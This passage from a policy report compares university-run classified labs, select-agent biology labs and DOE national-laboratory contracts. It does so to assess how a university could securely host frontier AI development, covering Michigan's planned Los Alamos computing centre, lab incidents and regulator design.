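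According to Rohde, Columbia, Cornell and Chicago also cut their ties to defence laboratories. Rohde's broader claim that universities withdrew from such relationships over fifty years ago is too sweeping, because MIT kept its Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins kept its Applied Physics Laboratory, both of which are now very large. Neither laboratory was in the middle of a campus, which helped the universities keep them.

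### How secret research works now

A university that wants to do classified research needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for particular work. Officials then check whether foreigners own, control or influence the university, and whether it has somewhere secure to keep the material. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects most cleared contractors. The Department of Energy has its own clearances for information about nuclear weapons.

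The people who control the organisation normally need clearances as well. Investigating every trustee would be awkward, so university boards usually pass a resolution that puts a few cleared managers in charge of classified contracts and excludes the other trustees from the information. This is sensible administration, but it means that most members of the board, which is legally responsible for the university, agree in advance not to know what some of the university's employees are doing.

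Each researcher also needs a personal clearance and a specific reason to see the material. With rare exceptions, only American citizens qualify. The government, not the university, investigates applicants and decides whether to clear them. It can draw on criminal and intelligence records, and keeps checking people after it clears them. This solves one of the harder problems with screening people who work on a secret model, but only for work the government has agreed to classify.

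The Defense Department also has long-term relationships with about 15 university-affiliated research centres, of which APL is the largest. It can give them contracts without competition so that they keep skills the military needs. Not all of them do mainly secret work. The one at the University of Southern California, for example, is known for training simulations. Lincoln belongs to another category, federally funded research and development centres, which work closely with the government and generally are not allowed to compete with companies for contracts.

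| | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Johns Hopkins APL |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1951, for air defence | 1942, for the proximity fuze |
| Site | An air force base in Lexington, outside Boston | Its own campus in Laurel, between Baltimore and Washington |
| Staff | About 4,000 | More than 8,000 |
| Legal form | A federal centre that MIT runs under contract | A company that the university wholly owns |
| Link to teaching | Some MIT students do research there | Many staff teach part-time engineering courses |

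Either laboratory has enough people for a frontier AI project, and both have hired engineers with security clearances on contracts without tenure for decades. Their links to teaching are limited. An APL engineer who teaches an evening master's course can pass on general skills but not the restricted work they do during the day.

Neither is known to have a computer large enough for frontier AI development. In October 2025 Lincoln unveiled a machine with more than 600 Nvidia GPUs and called it the most powerful AI supercomputer at any American university. The first phase of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GPUs.

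Several leading universities still forbid secret research on campus. In 2002, as the government tightened security after the September 11 attacks, an MIT committee recommended that the campus stay free of classified research and that no student should need a clearance to write a thesis. Professors who wanted to do secret work could go to Lincoln Laboratory. Harvard does not accept classified research. Stanford's openness policy, which dates from 1969, also excludes unclassified research that requires secrecy, with narrow exceptions. A secret frontier model in Stanford's computer science department would therefore break the university's rules even if the government had not classified it.

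### How well have these laboratories kept their secrets?

It is hard to tell how well universities protect classified research, because the most useful evidence is not public. Government inspectors rate each contractor's security on a five-step scale from unsatisfactory to superior, but they do not publish the ratings for individual sites. Good results are easier to find than bad ones, because the winners of security awards announce them. The Texas A&M University System, for example, has won government recognition for its security programme. When a laboratory loses classified information, the government may not disclose the loss.

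No spy case at Lincoln or APL is as well known as those at Los Alamos, which the University of California ran for more than sixty years. This is mildly encouraging but, for the reasons just given, weak evidence.

The incidents that did become public mostly involved unclassified networks. In 2009 APL had to disconnect its unclassified network from the internet after hackers got in. In 2019 Accenture reported that Chinese hackers seeking naval technology had targeted at least 27 universities, including MIT, Penn State and the University of Washington. Penn State and Washington both have laboratories that work for the Navy. The cybersecurity allegations that Penn State and Georgia Tech paid to settle also concerned unclassified information.

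So the classified networks, which have no ordinary connection to the internet, may well have stayed secure even though the networks around them were breached. This is only partly reassuring for a university hosting AI development. It could keep the model weights on an isolated network, but the chat messages and draft papers that contain algorithmic insights would tend to end up on a network connected to the internet, as they do at AI companies.

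### The centre Michigan is planning with Los Alamos

The University of Michigan is preparing to host secret computing again, this time as a landlord. According to The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*, Los Alamos sought a partner to help meet its future needs for computers and scientists, and compared offers from several universities and states. Steven Ceccio, the engineering professor who leads the project, says this is the first time the laboratory has expanded with a university in this way. Michigan wanted to build on campus but lacked adequate power lines there, so it chose a site by the Huron River in Ypsilanti Township.

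The money is less settled than the total of $1.25 billion suggests.

| Source | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, directly | $220 million | The regents have approved $785 million of construction costs |
| Financing the university arranges | $630 million | Covered by the same vote, in part |
| Los Alamos | $300 million | No funds committed |
| State of Michigan | $100 million | Approved in December 2024, but a bill in the legislature would take it back |

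Los Alamos told Giella that it has no further obligation to the university, and that the classified centre is not in its parent agency's budget plans for future years. In a July 2026 letter to Debbie Dingell, who represents the area in Congress, the university's president and the director of Los Alamos acknowledged that the laboratory was expanding its computing in New Mexico and had not finalised or budgeted for anything beyond its next machine (Grasso, 2026). The university could end up with a very expensive building designed for a laboratory that has not committed to using it.

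Rohde points out that the university's $850 million share is more than the $699 million of its own money it spent on all research in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $850 million covers several years of construction, much of it financed and perhaps repaid from rent, while the $699 million covers one year of spending. It is still a very large commitment for a building whose space will mostly be closed to the university's own researchers.

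Los Alamos would get about 83% of the floor space in the University of Michigan's proposed data centre. The centre would use about 50 megawatts at first and up to 100 several years later. Exchange Monitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports plans for two computers that together need 55 megawatts, one of them reserved for restricted nuclear weapons data. The university expected to start construction in late 2027 and open the centre in 2030. Giella's report, published after the regents' vote, gives 2031 as the opening date.

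The first phase of Colossus 2 needs about 2.2 kilowatts for each GPU. At that rate, the whole Michigan centre could run roughly 23,000 such chips at 50 megawatts or 46,000 at 100. If they all worked on one job, they could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine months at 50 megawatts or five months at 100. If the academic building got power in proportion to its floor space, it would have around 8,000 chips at full size, twice as many as Horizon. Better chips will improve these figures by 2030, but the frontier will have advanced too. Nobody has proposed training a frontier model at the centre.

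### What would the computers be for?

The university emphasizes research on brain surgery, new medicines and extreme weather, but Los Alamos has confirmed that it would also do nuclear weapons research. The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center* (2026) quotes the laboratory's deputy director for science, Patrick Fitch, answering yes when a reporter asked whether the laboratory would use its part for this purpose. Salem's *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports that a spokesperson later confirmed this would include research on plutonium pits, the cores of the weapons. The university says that nobody will make or store nuclear material at the site. Los Alamos does not dispute this, but it is a separate question from whether the site will be used for weapons research.

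In *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* (Epperson, 2026), Ceccio said that the centre's main purpose was to continue Los Alamos's existing classified work. Dylan Spaulding, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that universities had long collaborated with the weapons programme, but that the amount of classified work set this project apart. When Epperson asked for details, the university and Los Alamos mostly referred the questions to each other.

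The collaboration already involves AI. The director of Los Alamos told Exchange Monitor that large language models are useful in a classified setting because the records of past nuclear tests are too large for one person to absorb. The laboratory can train openly available models on its own secret material to fill gaps in their knowledge. This is a much smaller job than frontier development, but it means someone will be guarding secret model weights.

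The open part of the partnership may benefit the university more than the supercomputer would. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) describes a plan to lease 11,800 square feet of ordinary office space in Ann Arbor for about 75 people, mostly existing Los Alamos employees. They would work with the university on AI, computing, physics, security and materials. The university already has joint appointments with Los Alamos and $40 million in research contracts from it. None of this requires a classified computer nearby, though Los Alamos might have offered less without the prospect of one.

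### What the university says about security

The university's public statements on security appear to conflict. On its project page, the university tells worried neighbours that places that handle sensitive information are in specialised federal sites, "not university-based research environments". The same page later lists classified research among the uses of the federal building. Both statements could be true if the federal building counts as a federal site, but a neighbour reading the first would reasonably conclude that no secret work would be done next door.

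Besides the guards and badged doors, Grasso's letter to Dingell mentions cameras and an "unobtrusive" perimeter. The university's police would provide security in coordination with Los Alamos, the county sheriff and the state police. Grasso adds that local police normally remain the main responders at off-campus university sites, and that the agencies still have to agree on who does what.

The classified rooms would have to meet federal rules regardless of what these descriptions say, so the descriptions probably leave out most of the security plan, which would be strange to publish. But nothing in them supports the idea that a university adds anything to the protection of classified computers. Los Alamos would provide the demanding parts of that protection.

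The university would also do little supervising. Rohde reports that its officials admit they probably won't know what the federal side computes. Willow Run at least had a committee of cleared officials. A landlord usually doesn't need to know what a tenant is working on. That lack of knowledge may be tolerable for nuclear simulations, which the Department of Energy oversees.

### The fight with the township

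Ypsilanti Township has about 54,000 residents and an income per head of $36,000, against $53,000 for the whole county. Its leaders object that a richer neighbour is putting the project there instead of in Ann Arbor. They learned of the final site by text message, moments before the August 2026 announcement, according to Gardner (2026). The university did not have to consult them, because Michigan's public universities have constitutional autonomy and can ignore local zoning, as Michigan Public's *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti* explains. The university also pays no property tax.

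Residents worry about electricity, noise, property values and the river. At full size, the centre could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day. The university says it will pay for its own electrical substation, take no water from the river and consider cooling with reclaimed wastewater. It also expects the project to create more than 200 permanent research jobs. These answers have persuaded few people. Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026) describes a September meeting at which residents cursed the university's panel and accused its members of lying. Somebody asked whether anyone on the panel had the authority to stop the project, and was told that no one did.

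Some of the opposition is about security. The township's attorney called the centre a "Tier 1 High Value Target". Grasso answered that no state or federal agency had classified it that way. Two outside physicists told Epperson that the centre was unlikely to make the township a target. Rohde and a union of graduate student workers object to the nuclear work itself.

Dingell (2026) told the university in August that it could not keep disregarding the community's opposition "simply because it disagrees with them". In November the regents approved the computing centre, along with $5 million over five years for local partnerships. The one regent who voted no said the university had failed to talk properly to the people most affected. The township now says it will sue (Samilton, 2026, *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*). The local water authority has approved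 a 12-month ban on supplying data centres, and Democrats in the state legislature want to end the university's exemption from local planning rules.

Any large data centre in Michigan in 2026 would face much of this. Secrecy makes it harder to settle, because the university cannot answer some of the questions and does not control the answers to others. A university hosting frontier AI development would have the same trouble and would need more electricity.

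### What carries over to a frontier model

The way universities organise classified research would carry over fairly well to frontier AI. A university can own a laboratory with thousands of staff, keep it physically separate, hire people on different terms from professors and run it for decades. A separate institute for frontier AI would be an unusual version of Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory, but recognisably the same kind of organisation.

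The legal protection for classified research would not automatically extend to AI. The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act can make secret no matter who develops it. There is no equivalent law for AI. A university that trained a model with its own money, or a company's, could not get security clearances for the team or have the building inspected merely because the model was dangerous. It would have to rely on employment contracts and trade-secret law, as Google does. A government contract could therefore be worth having for the security alone, although the government would then have a large say in who used the model and what anyone could publish about it.

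The job market is different too. Engineers who left Willow Run knowing missile designs had few places to use them, mostly other cleared contractors. Clearances help to keep out spies, but they do not stop an AI researcher from leaving a secret project and using its training methods at any rival company the following week.

Oversight is the hardest part. People want universities involved in frontier AI partly because they hope for a more neutral check on what gets built. If the university is only a landlord, as in Michigan, it could be the last to learn that there is a dangerous model on its land. A frontier host could copy Willow Run's cleared committee, and perhaps add outside AI safety experts with the power to stop a training run. The members could not tell their colleagues what they had seen, so the rest of the university would have to trust their judgment. This would be much weaker than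 ordinary academic scrutiny, but stronger than the oversight Michigan's regents seem likely to get. In a tenant facility, the university would have to write this right of oversight into the lease before it built anything, while the tenant still needed something from it.

A university should also expect that it may one day want to stop hosting frontier AI development. Michigan, MIT and Stanford all gave up laboratories within a few years of each other, after decades of profitable secret research, because opinion on campus had changed. Those laboratories had their own staff and buildings, so they could leave and take their secrets with them. A frontier project spread through a computer science department would be much harder to detach. The university would have to move the weights, replace the professors who stayed behind, and rely on doctoral students to keep what they had learned secret.

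## What do high-containment biology laboratories show?

Dozens of American universities keep germs that could kill many people, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. A federal regulator inspects their laboratories and can order them to stop work. Unlike most classified research, this work is open to foreign students and usually leads to published papers, which makes it closer to what supporters of academic AI have in mind. Its failures are also much better documented than those of classified research.

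### Safety, security and the four levels

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) roughly defines biosafety as preventing accidental infections and escapes, and biosecurity as preventing theft, loss and deliberate misuse. A sealed room with filtered air helps with biosafety but does little to stop an employee from stealing a vial.

Biosafety levels (BSL) describe how a laboratory contains what it works on.

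| Level | Typical germs | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Strains that do not normally make healthy adults ill | Open benches, lab coats, handwashing |
| BSL-2 | Germs of moderate danger, such as salmonella | Restricted entry; ventilated cabinets for work that creates splashes or fine droplets |
| BSL-3 | Germs that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Inward airflow, two sets of doors, all open work in cabinets |
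| BSL-4 | Often fatal germs with few or no treatments, such as Marburg virus | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust, showers on leaving |

RAND's Security Levels rank defences by the attacker they should stop, whereas biosafety levels depend mainly on the germ being handled. A BSL-4 laboratory is hard to get into, but most of its expensive equipment is meant to prevent accidents. The rules against theft come mainly from a separate programme.

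### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous germs and toxins listed as select agents. The rules apply to universities, companies and government laboratories, whoever pays for the research.

A laboratory must register before it may keep a select agent. It lists the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which the laboratory normally has to renew every three years. The laboratory also needs approval for significant changes. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024, officials approved 960 such changes that year, including 126 new research objectives.

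**FBI checks.** The FBI searches its records on everyone who applies for access, and repeats the search every three years. The law bars people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and people in the country unlawfully, among others. It also bars citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they are permanent residents. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore get approval, but could almost never get a security clearance. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred, none of them for suspected spying. A records check is unlikely to catch someone who has bad intentions but a clean past.

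**Extra review for the most dangerous agents.** The worst known insider case happened at a government laboratory. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. Ivins had kept his access to anthrax despite a long history of psychiatric problems, and tighter personnel rules followed.

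Since 2012, the agents most open to deliberate misuse, including anthrax, plague and Ebola, have belonged to a group called Tier 1. A laboratory must assess whether people are reliable and trustworthy before letting them work with a Tier 1 agent, and must keep assessing them afterwards. The university makes these assessments itself, so they depend on colleagues being willing to report each other.

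**Inventories and incident reports.** Laboratories must record what they hold and who enters the rooms. They must immediately report any theft, loss or release, and the programme passes reports of theft and loss to the FBI. A needle-stick injury or a bite from an infected animal counts as a release, even if nothing left the building.

**Inspections and suspension.** Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program may arrive unannounced, and the programme aims to send the laboratory a final report within 30 business days. If inspectors find a danger to health or safety, the programme can suspend all or part of the laboratory's work until the problem is fixed. It can also cancel the laboratory's registration or refer the case for fines.

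### What the 2024 figures show

| | All organisations | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Registered at the end of 2024 | 230 | 36%, or about 83 |
| Approved for BSL-3 work | 181 | 69 |
| Approved for BSL-4 work | 8 | 2 |
| Individual access approvals | 9,225 | 3,517 |

Universities and colleges are the largest group in the programme and have the most people with approved access. But the average academic organisation has only about 42 such people, fewer than half the number who worked on Apertus.

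The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and suspended nobody. Only 83 of the 273 reports of releases it received came from registered laboratories. Most of the others probably came from hospitals and testing laboratories that did not know what was in a sample. Registered laboratories gave 69 people medical checks or treatment, and none of the releases made anyone ill. The programme reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since it began in 2003. That count leaves out Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago geneticist who died in 2009 after catching plague, because the rules exempted the weakened strain that infected him.

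These figures are fairly reassuring about safety but are weaker evidence about theft. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024 and no thefts. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses were due to faulty records, such as a vial that someone had used up without noting it. If missing vials are usually explained as honest mistakes, a careful theft could be mistaken for one. A thief might not even need to take a vial, because bacteria can be grown from a drop taken from a flask, which would leave the vial count unchanged.

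### Texas A&M's unreported infections

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University helped colleagues with an experiment on *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long and sometimes severe fever. According to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, a 2007 study by Congress's auditors, she had a doctorate and long experience with tuberculosis, but no training in *Brucella* and no permission to work with it. She wore a respirator and loose-fitting glasses, which are adequate for tuberculosis, but the bacteria got in through her eyes.

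CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later but could not have known about the infection, because nobody at the university knew either. The researcher fell ill after more than six weeks, and a doctor first diagnosed flu. She worked out the likely cause when she remembered the experiment, and a state laboratory confirmed it in April. The university should then have told the CDC at once. Seven months later, GAO staff asked Texas A&M officials at a meeting whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the infection were there, and none of them mentioned it.

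Edward Hammond, an activist who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that monitored biodefence research, found out by using the Texas public-records law to get the university's documents. Texas A&M told the CDC about the infection in April 2007, a year after the diagnosis, according to *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Texas A&M then disclosed that other workers had been exposed to *Coxiella*, the bacterium that causes Q fever.

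On 30 June 2007 the CDC stopped all of Texas A&M University's work on select agents. The order affected five laboratories and 120 employees. Campus Safety's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that the agency had never halted all research at a site pending an inspection. The work was still suspended the following February, when the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine of its kind.

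HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a record kept by the health department's inspector general, lists allegations more serious than late paperwork, including unapproved experiments, researchers who had access without approval, an inaccurate inventory and missing entry records for at least seven rooms. The university denied liability. Its biosafety officer told GAO that he had no training in biosafety and had taken on the job as an extra duty when his predecessor retired. A university would make the same mistake if it gave the security of a frontier model to an already busy network manager.

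The fine was small compared with the other consequences. The university's president put biodefence at 1% of $570 million in annual research spending, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008), so the fine equalled about two months of biodefence spending. The suspension had already lasted more than seven months. Hammond thought bad publicity was the biggest deterrent. But GAO suggested that fear of bad publicity, like fear of losing grants, also discourages labs from reporting accidents.

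The case is strong evidence both that a regulator can close a university laboratory and that the regulator may not hear about a problem for a long time. The CDC's order came nearly 17 months after the infection. Registered laboratories reported 83 releases in 2024, which suggests that universities and others now report more readily, though nobody knows how many incidents they still don't report.

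### Missing vials in Lubbock and Galveston

Reporting went very differently for Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University in Lubbock. In January 2003 he told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock. He signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said investigators had misled him into signing.

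Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. A jury acquitted Butler of most of the plague charges, including lying to the FBI about the vials. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of which concerned money, mainly drug company payments that the university said it was owed a share of. The other three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. Butler went to prison for two years. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the vials.

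Many scientists took the Butler case as a warning about what happens to people who report a loss. Prosecutors could fairly reply that he broke other rules, and that the FBI could hardly ignore missing plague bacteria little more than a year after the anthrax letters. A university hosting frontier AI development would need staff to report a lost laptop within the hour, and they are less likely to do so if they expect investigators to go through ten years of their expenses.

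In March 2013 the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas announced that it could not find a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a deadly fever in Venezuela. The laboratory thought someone had probably destroyed it during cleaning, and no evidence of theft emerged. This time the university that runs the laboratory reported the loss promptly and publicly, and nobody went to prison. But like Butler, the laboratory could not prove what had happened to the missing material.

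Government laboratories have serious accidents too. GAO reported that in June 2014 a CDC scientist failed to sterilise plates of anthrax and sent them to a laboratory with weaker precautions. So the university record falls well short of ideal, but it is not clearly worse than the government's.

### Fifteen years in Boston

In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, chose the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston and Boston University to build large new laboratories with BSL-4 space. Both buildings were finished in 2008. Work in Galveston began soon afterward, but Boston University did not begin BSL-4 research until 2018.

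Boston University had chosen a site in a crowded part of the city, next to neighbourhoods where many residents were poor and black or Hispanic. The university also damaged its case for the new laboratory. In 2004 three of its researchers caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, from a sample they believed was harmless. The public did not learn of the infections until January 2005, while the laboratory was still going through its approvals.

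Residents and an environmental group sued in state and federal courts. In 2007 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that the state's environmental review had been inadequate, and a National Research Council panel criticised NIH's study of the risks. NIH had to do a much longer study, which it finished in 2012. The courts then sided with the university, and the city's health commission gave its final approval in December 2017. The lawsuits had some merit, since independent experts had also found the original risk study poor. But the delay kept an expensive laboratory from doing the work it was built for.

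Galveston had some advantages that are hard to copy. The medical school was the largest employer in a small city and already ran a smaller BSL-4 laboratory. It also began meeting residents early and gave them a standing committee. The obvious objection was to the site, a low island on the Gulf of Mexico. Hurricane Ike flooded much of the campus in September 2008, weeks before the laboratory's official opening, but did not seriously damage the new building.

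A frontier AI project could not survive a ten-year wait, because its computers would be obsolete before they were used. An escaped virus threatens the people next door first, whereas a stolen model is no more dangerous to them than to people on another continent. Neighbours would instead object to the noise and electricity demand, as Ypsilanti Township does, and perhaps to living beside a target. Local consent is therefore a poor test of whether a model is secure, though a university that ignores its neighbours may still end up in court.

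### New rules on dangerous research

Gain-of-function research changes a germ to give it new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Supporters say it helps scientists anticipate outbreaks and design vaccines, while critics fear it could start an outbreak. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to the most dangerous federally funded work of this kind and asked for a new policy within 120 days. Officials released the policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July, more than a year after the order.

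U.S. government policy bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society and is likely to have one of seven results, such as making a germ deadlier or helping it evade vaccines. If a project might fall under the ban, the university's review panel and then a single federal board must examine it before it can receive funding. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that work NIH paused in June 2025 stays suspended until the new system is running.

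Much of the enforcement still relies on researchers describing their own work. They must state in writing whether it falls under the policy, and the federal board may audit up to a quarter of the cases where they state that it does not. A university can lose its federal life-science money for up to five years over a false answer. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, under which Penn State and Georgia Tech paid to settle cybersecurity allegations. If an experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the government within 24 hours.

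The policy replaces rules based on lists of germs with a judgement about what an experiment might produce. This closes gaps but leaves more room for disagreement. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are too broad and would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One of the society's officers would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

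Universities that take federal money must also report potentially dangerous work that others fund. A case from 2022 shows why this matters. Boston University scientists combined parts of two strains of the Covid virus, and NIH officials complained that they had not heard about it beforehand. The university answered that its own panel and the city had approved the experiments and that NIH had not funded them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a similar extension for ordinary biosafety, which would cover all research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH funding. Neither rule would apply to a company that takes no federal money, although the select agent rules still would.

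### Where pathogens and models differ

Stealing a pathogen requires entering the laboratory or recruiting someone inside it, whereas a thief in another country may be able to copy model weights remotely. The original files would stay in place, so an inventory that counts copies would not reveal the theft. Computer records can be better than freezer records, but an intruder with administrator privileges may be able to alter them.

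Model weights are easier to guard than pathogens in one respect. A thief can grow a tiny sample of bacteria into as much as they want, while a small part of a model is nearly useless. This is why a cap on outgoing data is so valuable for protecting weights, and there is no equivalent for pathogens.

Most select agents also exist in nature, so someone trying to obtain anthrax has sources other than university laboratories. In 2024 the programme received 1,484 reports from laboratories that had identified a select agent, mostly in samples from patients and animals. A new frontier model may exist in only one place, so the host's security matters more, at least until other developers catch up.

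Containment also works best when people know what they are containing. Doctors had studied Marburg virus for decades before Galveston opened, so the laboratory could choose its precautions in advance. AI developers learn what a new model can do by testing it, after months of training have already produced weights that someone could steal. A model can also act on its own during those tests, so the closest AI equivalent to a sealed room is a closed network.

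Gain-of-function research is a better comparison on this point, because nobody knows for certain what an altered virus will do. Under the 2026 policy, experts judge beforehand whether a dangerous result is reasonably likely, and scientists must stop if they are surprised. An AI developer could work the same way, making forecasts from small trial models and running tests at set points in the training run.

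The select agent rules offer little help with algorithmic insights, because they mainly control materials rather than knowledge. In 2011 two teams, one of them at the University of Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board first asked them to leave out key details and then relented. Journals published both papers in 2012, so the method is public even though the laboratories could lock up the virus.

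### What an AI regulator could copy

Licensing is the most obvious feature to borrow. Before the main training run, a university would have to register its site, computers and staff, and pass an inspection. But pathogen licensing can be very slow. Of the 15 new applications that officials considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019. An AI regulator would do better to license a site for a broad type of work and require further approval only for large training runs or new uses of the model.

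Personnel approval would transfer well to AI development. An FBI check is much quicker than a full security clearance, does not exclude most foreigners and draws on records that a university cannot see. The university could add the continuing assessments used for Tier 1 agents for the few people who can access the model weights. Neither would reliably stop a patient spy, so the university would still need to monitor what people do with the files.

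Inspectors would need different skills to check logs, look for unregistered copies and test the cap on outgoing data, and they could hire specialists to attempt a break-in. They still could not rule out that someone had copied the weights. A pathogen laboratory that leaves the programme must document that it has destroyed its agents or passed them to another registered laboratory, but a university could never prove that it had kept no copy of a model.

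Mandatory reporting needs the most improvement. GAO cited aviation, where investigators analyse mistakes without blaming one person, and some anonymity for individuals would probably have helped at Texas A&M too. An AI regulator could go further by having the monitoring system alert an outside body directly, so that the regulator would not depend on the university to report its own mistakes.

The power to suspend work makes the other rules credible. The state AI laws that might apply to a university mostly require it to publish plans and report incidents. A regulator that could stop a training run would have far more influence, although it would have to decide who guarded the model weights while the run was stopped. It should have the same power over companies, because otherwise developers could avoid it by working elsewhere than at universities.

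Such a regulator should also be independent of whoever pays for the model. NIH both funds biology and sets many of the rules for it. According to Reason (2025), biosafety advocates want gain-of-function research to be overseen from outside the department that funds it, which would take an act of Congress. A frontier model at a university would probably depend on government money, and an agency that had spent billions of dollars on the model and wanted to use it would find it hard to order the university to stop.

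## What do university contracts to run national laboratories show?

Universities run, or help run, 11 of the 16 US Department of Energy national laboratories that are run by contractors. The government provides the site, the money and the security rules. A similar arrangement for frontier AI development would solve several problems that a university could not solve alone. But this arrangement has not reliably protected secrets. Los Alamos repeatedly lost control of classified material while the University of California ran it, and bringing in companies to help run it did not clearly fix the problem.

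### How the contracts work

Universities run national laboratories under management-and-operating contracts. The Department of Energy is the only agency that uses these contracts, according to its *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025). They date from the Second World War, when the army needed physicists from universities and engineers from industry to build the atomic bomb. Congress kept the arrangement when it created the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, in 1946.

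The contractor employs the laboratory's staff. The department has about 100,000 contractor employees across all its sites and only 14,000 employees of its own. The workforce normally stays when a new contractor takes over. The contractor is usually a company created to run that one site, and it can work for others only if the department allows it.

The department chooses what the laboratory works on and oversees its security and safety, but the university has a good deal of freedom in how it does the work. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission compared the relationship to the one between a company and its branch offices. In 1982 the Supreme Court described a looser relationship, saying these contractors had "substantial autonomy" in their operations and purchasing.

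The department reimburses the contractor's costs and usually pays a fee that depends on yearly grades. WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026) reports that the University of Chicago's company earned $6 million for running Argonne in fiscal 2025, or 94% of the available fee. The contractor at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, earned about $3.5 million, or 91%. That was less than half a per cent of Fermilab's budget of roughly $760 million. Losing part of such a fee would matter little to a large university, but the department also uses the grades to decide whether to renew the contract, and losing that would hurt more.

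The government also carries much of the financial risk. Since 1958 it has indemnified contractors against claims from nuclear accidents, but that protection would not cover claims from people harmed by a stolen AI model. The government has other powers to indemnify contractors against unusual risks, and a university should ask it to use them before agreeing to run a laboratory that trains a frontier model.

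### Which laboratories do universities run?

The table is based on the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), which gives the position in July 2026.

| Laboratory | Main work | Universities | Other partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons | California, Texas A&M | Battelle |
| Lawrence Livermore | Nuclear weapons | California | Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum |
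| Argonne | Open science | Chicago | None |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Open science | California | None |
| SLAC | Open science | Stanford | None |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Open science | Princeton | None |
| Ames | Open science | Iowa State | None |
| Fermilab | Open science | Chicago | Universities Research Association |
| Jefferson | Open science | Virginia Tech | Southeastern Universities Research Association |
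| Brookhaven | Open science | Stony Brook | Battelle |
| Oak Ridge | Mostly open science | Tennessee | Battelle |

Battelle is a non-profit that specialises in running laboratories. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs Sandia, the third weapons laboratory. No university now runs a weapons laboratory alone.

The open-science laboratories publish most of their work and welcome visiting researchers, including many foreigners. The weapons laboratories do some open research, but most of their central work requires a security clearance. A law that took effect in 2025 bars citizens of China, Russia and some other countries from the non-public parts of weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. A secret frontier project would fit more easily into a weapons laboratory, but supporters of academic AI mostly want something like an open-science laboratory.

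### The reactor under the stands

The first nuclear reactor shows how a dangerous project can end up on a campus without the university's consent. Arthur Compton, who led the University of Chicago's wartime Metallurgical Laboratory, had planned to build the reactor in the Argonne forest, about 25 miles from the city. When a labour dispute delayed construction there, the physicist Enrico Fermi told Compton that his team could safely build it on campus instead. Compton agreed without asking the university's president, Robert Hutchins, because he expected Hutchins would have to refuse.

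The reactor first ran on 2 December 1942, in a crowded part of Chicago, with no radiation shield or cooling system. It produced about half a watt. Early the next year the team took it apart and rebuilt it in the forest, and the organisation became Argonne National Laboratory in 1946.

Fermi's calculations were right, and a serious accident was unlikely at such low power. But the university's president, who would have had to answer for an accident, had no say. An AI developer waiting for a secure building would be under similar pressure to start training in an ordinary one. Moving the project to a secure site later would help less than it did in Chicago, because somebody might already have copied the weights.

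### Los Alamos under the University of California

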